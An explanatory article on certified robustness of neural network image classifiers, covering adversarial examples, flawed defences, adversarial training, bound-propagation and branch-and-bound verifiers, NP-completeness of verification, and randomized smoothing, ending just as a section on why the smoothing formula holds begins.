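# Certified robustness of deep neural networks and the research incentives around it

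## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that a neural network's decision on a particular input stays the same under every change to that input within a stated limit. Researchers began to develop certificates because image classifiers that do very well on ordinary test pictures can fail when those pictures are changed too slightly for a person to notice. A larger line of work builds defences against these failures and tests them by attacking them, but many of its published defences turned out not to work. The subject includes the mathematical questions of what anyone can prove about a network and how much accuracy is lost in doing so. It also includes the question of whether conferences, benchmarks and competitions reward the work that would make networks robust.

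### From pixels to a decision

Most of this research concerns image classification. A digital image is a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale or three per pixel in colour, which software usually scales to run from 0 (black) to 1. An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers. One from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. The network is a function f that takes the list x and returns a score for each class, and its decision is the class with the highest score. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and, in the most common design, replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low score.

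An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a network gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change, in straight-line distance, that would make a network put an image in a wrong class of their choosing. They succeeded for every network and sample they studied. In one comparison on MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still got 51% of them right. Changes computed for the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

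*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the near-linearity of neural networks. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score shifts by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 (invented numbers), the score shifts by 3.9, although no pixel moves by more than a tenth of its range. Random noise has much less effect because it pushes some terms up and others down, so most of the changes cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the same idea gives a one-step attack on them. This attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. At ε = 0.25,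 it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. It is less clear whether near-linearity is the whole cause, and theoretical work continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### What the threat model fixes

Proving anything about "slight" changes requires defining them. The definition is part of the threat model, which, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), sets out the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

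The attacker usually aims for any wrong answer from the network, and sometimes for a particular one. The attacker may normally replace the original image x₀ with any image x that satisfies ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation radius and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel separately, whereas the ℓ2 norm limits the straight-line distance between the images, so an attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. Usual values of ε on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

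These sets are not interchangeable. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit. Conversely, an ℓ2 certificate at radius 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 2.3/255. A reader can therefore learn very little from a certified result quoted without its norm and radius. A certificate also does not cover changes outside its set, such as rotating a picture, putting a sticker on a road sign, or making a change of 9/255 where the limit was 8/255. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited", but defend it because it is exact enough to test.

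Under the strict white-box assumption, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. A certificate applies equally to both, because it covers every x in the allowed set, regardless of how the attacker found it.

### One number to bound

Let c be the correct class of x₀ and F(x) the network's decision on x. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

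F(x) = c for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

That is a claim about a vast number of images, but it reduces to a claim about one number. Define the margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_c(x) − max f_k(x), with the maximum over all classes k ≠ c.

The network's decision is c as long as m(x) is positive, so it is locally robust at x₀ exactly when the minimum of m(x) over the allowed set is above zero. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, poses the problem this way, with one minimisation for each rival class.

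Suppose a picture of a 7 gets a score of 5.2 for "7" and 3.1 for "1", the runner-up. Its margin is 2.1. An attack searches the allowed set for images with a lower margin. If the lowest it finds is 0.4, the true minimum is at most 0.4 and could still be negative. If it finds −0.2, it has found an adversarial example, and the image is not robust. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such a property, typically by computing a lower bound on the margin. It replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a simpler, larger set, called a relaxation, and computes the lowest margin there. If that bound is 0.1, the true minimum is at least 0.1 and the image is certified. A bound of −0.6 is inconclusive, because the image may be vulnerable or the relaxation may just be loose.

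A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can prove or disprove every property, given enough time. Statistical certificates weaken soundness a little. If an input is not robust, the method may still certify it with a small probability chosen in advance, such as 0.1%.

The certificate is also local, so it covers only x₀ and its surroundings, not other images the network may receive. It does not establish that the decision on x₀ is right unless somebody has supplied the correct label.

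### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack is a search for adversarial examples, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. For example, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the fast gradient sign method was designed to be fast, not to find the closest adversarial example. Random trials are even less effective. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

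*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a subtler case. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When a network's scores are very far apart, the loss is so flat that computer arithmetic rounds its gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 model with this property and divided all its scores by a constant. This cannot change any of the model's decisions, since the highest score stays the highest, but the attack began to work and the measured robustness fell.

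Many published defences owed their results to such effects. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Some cleaned up the image before classification with a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran that step as normal but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. With this and two related techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The sample carries some weight because they did not choose the defences for being easy to break.

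Defenders then learned to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence in question, but this helped less than one might hope. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences from leading conferences, although the defenders had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The same year, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, and ran it on over 50 models from 35 papers. A version of the test that needed slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and for 13 models AutoAttack lowered the reported figure by more than 10%.

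The problem continued despite these lessons. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a paper at a top security conference that claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5. This is impossible because such an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, which limits any classifier to about 10% accuracy on the ten classes. Changing one line of the evaluation code reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

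Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. Certificates are an attempt to show this directly.

### Adversarial training

One defence in the ICLR 2018 group held up. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried it with their one-step attack, and cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that one-step training is not enough at larger radii, because the network overfits to that attack and remains open to stronger ones. They wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

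minimise over weights θ the average, over training images (x, y), of [ max over allowed changes δ of the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attacker produces. Computing the inner maximum exactly and making it low enough on an image would certify that image. An exact computation takes too much computing time, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and moves the image back inside the allowed set after each one. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the results clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient searches do not miss much, though the researchers acknowledged that isolated, worse points could exist.

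On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network classified 87.3% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, because the better searches found more images that it misclassified.

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claim (they measured 47%), and adversarial training became the main empirical defence. It has since improved a great deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, at 93.6% accuracy on unchanged images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, again at 8/255. Robust models are still less accurate on unchanged images than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. Their robustness also does not carry over well to other threat models, a limit that *Laundering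 AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists alongside poor scaling to large networks.

### Three accuracies and a fourth that nobody sees

Papers in this field report three percentages of a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has certified at the stated radius. The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change, but this is usually infeasible to compute for large networks.

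Ten imaginary test images show how these fit together.

| Images | Unchanged image | Does an adversarial example exist? | Attacks | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | correct | no | fail | certifies |
| 5–6 | correct | no | fail | cannot decide |
| 7 | correct | yes | fail | cannot decide |
| 8–9 | correct | yes | succeed | cannot decide |
| 10 | wrong | (already wrong) | – | – |

Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy 70% (images 1 to 7), true robust accuracy 60% (images 1 to 6) and certified accuracy 40%. This order holds in general. A sound verifier never certifies a vulnerable image, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy. A successful attack produces a real adversarial example, so every truly robust image survives every attack, and true robust accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy. With a statistical certificate, the bound on certified accuracy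 holds except with a small error probability.

Empirical robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy either, since the attacker can leave the image unchanged. This provides a simple check on reported results. The defence that Carlini broke failed this check, with a reported accuracy of 83% without an attack and 94% under attack.

Images 5 to 7 cause most of the difficulty. Neither the attack nor the verifier distinguishes image 7 from the other two, and a wide gap between the empirical and certified figures can result from weak attacks, loose bounds or both.

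### Two questions about incentives

A weak attack raises a defence's empirical robustness figure, whereas a weak verifier lowers its certified one. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to try as hard as they can to break their own finished defences. This is good advice, but following it works against their chances of publication. Certification removes the incentive to test a defence weakly, though researchers can still choose a radius, dataset or baseline that makes their results look better.

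Complaints about incentives in this field often conflate two claims that need different evidence. One is that incentives reduce the amount of robustness research, because clean accuracy is easier to improve and brings more recognition. The other is that they misdirect robustness research towards weak evaluations, small gains on familiar datasets, or threat models that few real attackers would keep to. Either could be true without the other. Carlini reckons that hundreds of people, if not thousands, are able to break flawed defences, and finds it strange that dozens are not racing to do it. If he is right, at least this part of the field is not short of capable people. His is only one opinion, though he has broken over 30 defences, and he guesses that the cause is people not realising how hard the problem is, rather than incentives. Counting papers can help measure the amount of research,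 but detecting misdirection requires remeasuring the reported gains under equal conditions.

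## Proofs for a trained network

A verifier certifies an image by showing that the margin stays above zero for every allowed change. There are several ways to compute a lower bound on the margin of a trained network, and the tighter bounds generally take longer. The following margin comes from a network small enough to work through by hand:

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 0.5·x₂) + 0.8, with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1.

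A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The two ReLUs receive p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ + 0.5·x₂. The lowest margin is 0.3, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where p is 0 and q is 0.5. The network is therefore robust on this square of inputs, but the methods that need the least computation cannot prove it.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. This puts p between −2 and 2, and q between −1.5 and 1.5. Applying ReLU to both ends puts ReLU(p) between 0 and 2, and ReLU(q) between 0 and 1.5. The margin is then at least 0 − 1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7, which is inconclusive.

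The bound is loose because IBP treats the two neurons as independent. ReLU(q) reaches 1.5 only at (1, 1), where ReLU(p) is 2, not 0. In a deep network the error builds up, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. But IBP needs very little compute. Li and colleagues give the amount for l layers of w neurons as proportional to l·w², roughly the same as for running the network. This is one reason researchers also use interval bounds as a training loss.

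### A line above and a line below each ReLU

Linear bounds track how each neuron depends on the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that uses such bounds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) classifies DeepPoly in the same family.

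CROWN needs a range [l, u] for the input of each ReLU. If the range lies above zero, the ReLU is active and changes nothing. If it lies below zero, the ReLU is inactive and its output is 0. Neither case needs an approximation. A ReLU with l < 0 < u is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

Both ReLUs in the example are unstable. ReLU(p) has a plus sign in the margin, so a lower bound on the margin uses its lower line, α·p. ReLU(q) has a minus sign, so the bound uses its upper line, 0.5q + 0.75. Substituting both gives

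m ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + 0.5·x₂) − 0.75 + 0.8 = (α − 0.5)x₁ + (α − 0.25)x₂ + 0.05.

A linear function is easy to minimise over a square by setting each input to whichever end of its range lowers the result. The minimum is 0.05 − |α − 0.5| − |α − 0.25|, which is −0.2 for any α between 0.25 and 0.5. This is better than −0.7 because the contributions of x₁ and x₂ to the two neurons partly cancel, but it is still below zero.

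In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces the last layer of ReLUs with lines, which makes the bound a linear function of the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the input. It must first run the same procedure for every hidden neuron to obtain the ranges, so the total computation grows with l²·w³ for l layers of w neurons each. Zhang and colleagues could still bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00169, or about 0.43/255, against one randomly chosen wrong class per image. That was 26% more than its predecessor Fast-Lin achieved, but far below the usual radius of 8/255.

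### Choosing the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much worse than others. CROWN's default is α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For p, the range is symmetric (u = |l| = 2), so every slope leaves the same area. The default is then α = 1, which gives a bound of −1.2, worse than the interval bound. Fast-Lin makes the upper and lower lines parallel, which here gives α = 0.5 and a bound of −0.2.

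Choosing the slopes by their effect on the final bound is more reliable. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts them by gradient ascent, a method now called α-CROWN. In the example, starting from α = 1, each reduction of 0.1 raises the bound by 0.2 until α reaches 0.5, after which further reductions do not raise it.

Linear programming (LP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, gives the same answer. An LP verifier confines each unstable ReLU to a triangle whose sides are the upper line and the two lower limits ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. In the example, its minimum is −0.2, at (1, −1), where the relaxation lets ReLU(q) be 1.0 although its true value is 0.5. Xu and colleagues point out that the best slopes always match the LP bound if both methods start from the same ranges for the hidden neurons. α-CROWN can find a tighter bound than such an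 LP because it also tunes the slopes that determine those ranges. It also runs well on graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound many problems at once.

### Branch and bound

No slope is enough to prove the example, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases. Splitting on the sign of q removes the approximation at that neuron.

- If q ≤ 0, ReLU(q) is 0, so m = ReLU(p) + 0.8, which is at least 0.8.
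- If q ≥ 0, ReLU(q) equals q, so m ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) − x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.8 = (α − 1)x₁ + (α − 0.5)x₂ + 0.8. For any α from 0.5 to 1, the minimum over the square is 0.3.

Every input belongs to at least one of these cases and both bounds are positive, which proves the property.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and computes a lower bound for each. It closes a case when the bound is positive, and stops if it finds a real adversarial example. Otherwise it splits the case on another unstable neuron. Once it has split every unstable neuron, only linear problems remain, but by then the number of cases may be enormous.

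Older verifiers solved an LP for each case, which is slow. Bound propagation is faster but cannot easily use the condition that defines a case. For example, suppose the verifier splits on p instead. When p ≥ 0, ReLU(p) equals p, and with the same upper line for ReLU(q) as before, the bound is m ≥ 0.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.05. Its minimum over the square is −1.2, at (−1, −1). But p is −2 there, so this point is outside the case. An LP solver would exclude it, whereas plain bound propagation minimises over the whole square.

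Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by subtracting β·p from the bound, where β is zero or more. Since p ≥ 0 in this case, the subtraction can only lower the expression, and the bound stays valid:

m ≥ (0.5 − β)x₁ + (0.75 − β)x₂ + 0.05.

For any β from 0.5 to 0.75, the minimum over the square is now −0.2. β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to move a constraint into the function being minimised. β-CROWN assigns one to each split neuron and tunes the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

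Splitting on p also works, but only if the verifier recomputes the range of q. Without this step, the case p ≤ 0 has a bound of −0.2 as well. The condition p ≥ 0 narrows the range of q to [−0.5, 1.5], which changes the upper line for ReLU(q) to 0.75q + 0.375. With that line and a suitable β, the bound for p ≥ 0 rises to 0.05. The same update for p ≤ 0 gives 0.3.

Some combinations of signs are impossible. For example, no input makes x₁ + x₂ negative and x₁ + x₂ − 1 positive, but a search may still create that case. Xu and colleagues showed that plain bound propagation cannot always detect such cases, so a verifier could split every neuron and still reach no decision. They used an LP solver where necessary. Multipliers also help, because they can push the bound on an impossible case above zero, which lets the verifier discard it.

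Xu and colleagues reported a speedup of around 30 times over basic LP-based branch and bound, and Wang and colleagues reported up to three orders of magnitude. Both figures are the developers' own measurements. Much of the gain comes from moving the work to GPUs, to which LP solvers are poorly suited.

A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. *Closing the Loop* (2026) draws this distinction for networks that control physical systems. Cutting the example's square at x₁ = 0 gives bounds of 0.3 and 0.05 for the two halves, which also proves the property. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes two rules for choosing which side of the box to cut. One picks the longest side, and the other picks the side to which the bound appears most sensitive. Input splitting suits systems with few inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving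 the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

### Cuts and exact encodings

A cutting plane, or cut, tightens a relaxation without a split. It is a linear inequality that the real network satisfies at every allowed input but that some points of the relaxation violate. In the example, q = p − 0.5·x₂ and x₂ is at least −1, so q never exceeds p + 0.5. It follows that

ReLU(q) ≤ ReLU(p) + 0.5.

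The LP's solution at (1, −1), with ReLU(p) = 0 and ReLU(q) = 1.0, violates this inequality. Adding the cut gives m ≥ 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is the exact minimum. Useful cuts are harder to find in a real network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the methods described so far, has two components for finding them, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

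Cuts are a standard tool in mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), where some variables may take only whole values. A MILP can represent a ReLU exactly. In the version given by Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, a ReLU with input z and output y becomes

z = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺(1 − d), s ≤ M⁻·d, where d is 0 or 1.

Here M⁺ and M⁻ are limits on how far z can go above and below zero. If d is 0, s must be 0 and y equals z, so the ReLU is active. If d is 1, y must be 0. For q, both limits are 1.5. A MILP solver typically begins by allowing d to be a fraction. The constraints then combine to give y ≤ 0.5q + 0.75, the same upper line that CROWN uses. At (1, −1) the solver finds d = 1/3. Since d must be a whole number, the solver tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately, which splits the problem on the sign of q, much as branch and bound does. On smaller networks,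 α,β-CROWN passes the problem to a MILP solver, along with tight ranges from α-CROWN.

Another exact approach uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over logical choices with a solver for arithmetic. A simple encoding treats each ReLU as either active or inactive, so n ReLUs produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output and at first lets their values violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time and only occasionally splits a ReLU into cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues used it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, for which the simple encoding allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. NeuralSAT, a more recent SMT-based verifier, borrows clause learning from logic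 solvers, a technique that records why a combination of choices failed so that the search can avoid repeating it (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also claimed that exact verification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An NP problem is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

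A verifier must decide whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output, such as a margin of zero or less. Katz and colleagues showed that this is hard by translating a logic problem called 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not c" is 1 − c, and a clause with terms a, b and c has the value 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. A network can add up the clause values. An algorithm that could quickly decide whether this sum can equal the number of clauses would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

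Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this half of the proof. A network's inputs are real numbers, so a = b = c = 1/3 also gives a clause the value 1, although none of its terms is true. Katz and colleagues tried to keep inputs near 0 or 1, but their method still allowed some solutions that matched no true-or-false assignment. One way to close such a gap is to compute ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) for each input and require the result to be 0.5, which happens only when a is exactly 0 or 1.

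The other half of the proof has to show that "yes" answers are easy to check. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a bad input and running the network on it. This works only if some bad input has a reasonably short description, which they did not show. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active, which leaves an LP that a computer can solve quickly. A standard theorem about LPs then limits the length of the input's description. With both repairs, the original result stands. They also proved that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

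NP-completeness concerns the worst case and does not imply that the networks people train are hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange show that the difficulty lies in determining whether each ReLU is active or inactive, and they derive a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. A verifier needs to consider both cases only for unstable neurons, and a smaller perturbation radius usually leaves fewer of them. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues could ignore or discard many ReLUs, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

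The theorem also does not rule out fast verifiers that are sound but incomplete, such as CROWN, but a related result limits them. Li and colleagues report that, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius on every network. So any fast verifier has to be very loose on some networks, and finding out whether those include the networks anyone wants to use takes measurement.

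### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues measured this for a large class of verifiers that relax one neuron at a time, replacing each ReLU with a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The triangle is the smallest such region for a ReLU viewed as a function of its own input z. No verifier in the class can therefore give tighter bounds than an LP that uses triangles throughout, with the tightest ranges that the same relaxation can provide. Salman and colleagues proved that this limit also applies to methods that compute their bounds from the dual problem, in which one optimises multipliers instead of inputs.

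To compute the ceiling, they had to solve separate LPs for each network's hidden neurons for every image. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with error rates converted to accuracies in percent.

| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by MILP (one-hour limit) | Certified by the tightest LP | Certified by a fast method |
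|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 51.3 | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 96.7 | 84.1 | 65.6 | 38.4 | 28.7 |
| With a relaxation in the loss | 0.1 | 95.9 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 81.7 |

On the adversarially trained network, the MILP solver certified 27 percentage points more images than the tightest LP. Those images are robust, but no verifier in the class could have proved it. Solving the relaxation exactly would have gained only about 10 points over the fast method, so most of the loss came from the relaxation. The gap between the MILP solver and the tightest LP almost disappears on the network that had a relaxation in its training loss. A verifier's looseness therefore depends heavily on the network, and low certified accuracy is weak evidence that an ordinary network is vulnerable.

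A second experiment compared certified radii with the smallest adversarial changes that PGD found. For ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, PGD's changes were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. This comparison is less informative because it covered only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may exist because PGD missed smaller adversarial changes.

α-CROWN does not break through this barrier, even though it can beat an LP with fixed ranges, because the ceiling already assumes the best ranges. Branch and bound does get past it, since each split removes a source of error.

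It is also possible to get past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle describes ReLU(q) in terms of q alone, but q is itself a sum of inputs, and each input has its own limits. On the example's square,

ReLU(q) ≤ 0.375x₁ + 0.375x₂ + 0.75.

Checking this at the four corners is enough because ReLU(q) is convex. Setting α to 0.375 for ReLU(p) cancels the inputs and leaves m ≥ 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, which proves the property without a split or a constraint linking the two neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a verifier on inequalities of this type. On a standard collection of networks, the verifier's fast version outperformed the best possible triangle-based method.

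### Joint relaxations and better splits

Another option is to relax several neurons together. The cut ReLU(q) ≤ ReLU(p) + 0.5 was an example, since it links the outputs of two neurons that share their inputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that even joint relaxations over several layers cannot give exact bounds for every network. But any ReLU network can be rewritten as one that has the same output for every input and for which a joint relaxation of each layer is exact. No relaxation of single neurons can achieve this. Joint relaxations also need fewer splits to reach an exact answer.

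These results show what is possible in principle but leave open whether the extra constraints are worth the computing time. Li and colleagues say that time ranges from about the same as for linear bounds to exponential, depending on how many constraints the verifier allows. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes a compromise in which only some neurons get joint constraints. It also describes a problem with using splits alone: the search tree grows exponentially, and verifiers depend on heuristics to keep it small.

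The most important of these heuristics is the choice of which neuron to split. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds each split would produce, and keeps the best. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) generalises this trial step and treats FSB as the special case that looks one level ahead. Looking further ahead requires more computation per decision, so it is worthwhile only when it avoids enough cases later.

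*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) criticises existing rules for ignoring the point at which the relaxation fails. It proposes measuring each neuron's error at that point. In the worked example, the relaxed minimum is at (1, −1), where the relaxation has the correct value for ReLU(p) but overstates ReLU(q) by 0.5. The proposed rule would therefore split on q, which proves the property immediately. A rule that chose the neuron with the widest range would split on p and then have to recompute the range of q. A two-neuron example cannot show how much time the rule saves on a large network.

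Verifiers can also make each split more effective. In 2025, the developers of α,β-CROWN added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that need no further checking and tightens the ranges of hidden neurons after a split, much as the split on p narrowed the range of q. Kaulen and colleagues repeat the developers' claim that this reduces problem size and running time by over 50% on one kind of control problem.

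### What the finished proof covers

The proof applies to one network with fixed weights. Retraining the network, or rounding its weights to save memory, creates a different function that needs a new proof. Like any certificate, the proof also covers only one set of inputs. To measure certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a verifier therefore has to check each correctly classified image separately and rule out the nine other classes.

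A proof can also cover a set of inputs that is not built around a single example. Katz and colleagues proved that some of the collision-avoidance networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They could do this because the inputs were a few physical quantities, such as speed and course, which made the relevant region easy to define. Nobody knows how to define the set of all pixel values that show a cat, so certificates for image classifiers cover small neighbourhoods of particular pictures.

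Many verifiers also assume exact real-number arithmetic, as Ladner and colleagues note, but the computers that run networks round numbers. A lower bound of 0.3 leaves plenty of room for rounding errors, but one of 0.0000001 may not.

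## Statistical certificates from random noise

The verifiers described so far trace bounds through every layer of a network, which becomes too slow or too loose as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. If one class wins clearly enough, a short formula gives a radius around the input within which the outcome of the vote cannot change. The formula comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Lécuyer and colleagues had already used smoothing, with a looser guarantee, to build the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

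### From votes to a radius

Call the original network the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g is defined by

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c),

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them in four steps.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
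2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Fresh copies are necessary because the first batch favoured the candidate by selection.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true probability. With an error probability of 0.001, the bound is too high in at most one run in a thousand.
4. If p is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the ℓ2 radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

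Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label "dog". The lower bound is then just above 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

This version assumes the worst case, in which the remaining 1% all belongs to one rival class. With a separate upper bound p_B on the runner-up's probability, the general formula is R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which reduces to the simpler one when p_B = 1 − p.

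The number of votes limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, no image can be certified beyond a radius of 1.9, even if f returns "dog" for every input and the true radius is infinite. Well below this limit, extra votes make little difference. With 9,910 votes out of 10,000, the radius in the example would still be about 1.12.

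### Why the formula holds

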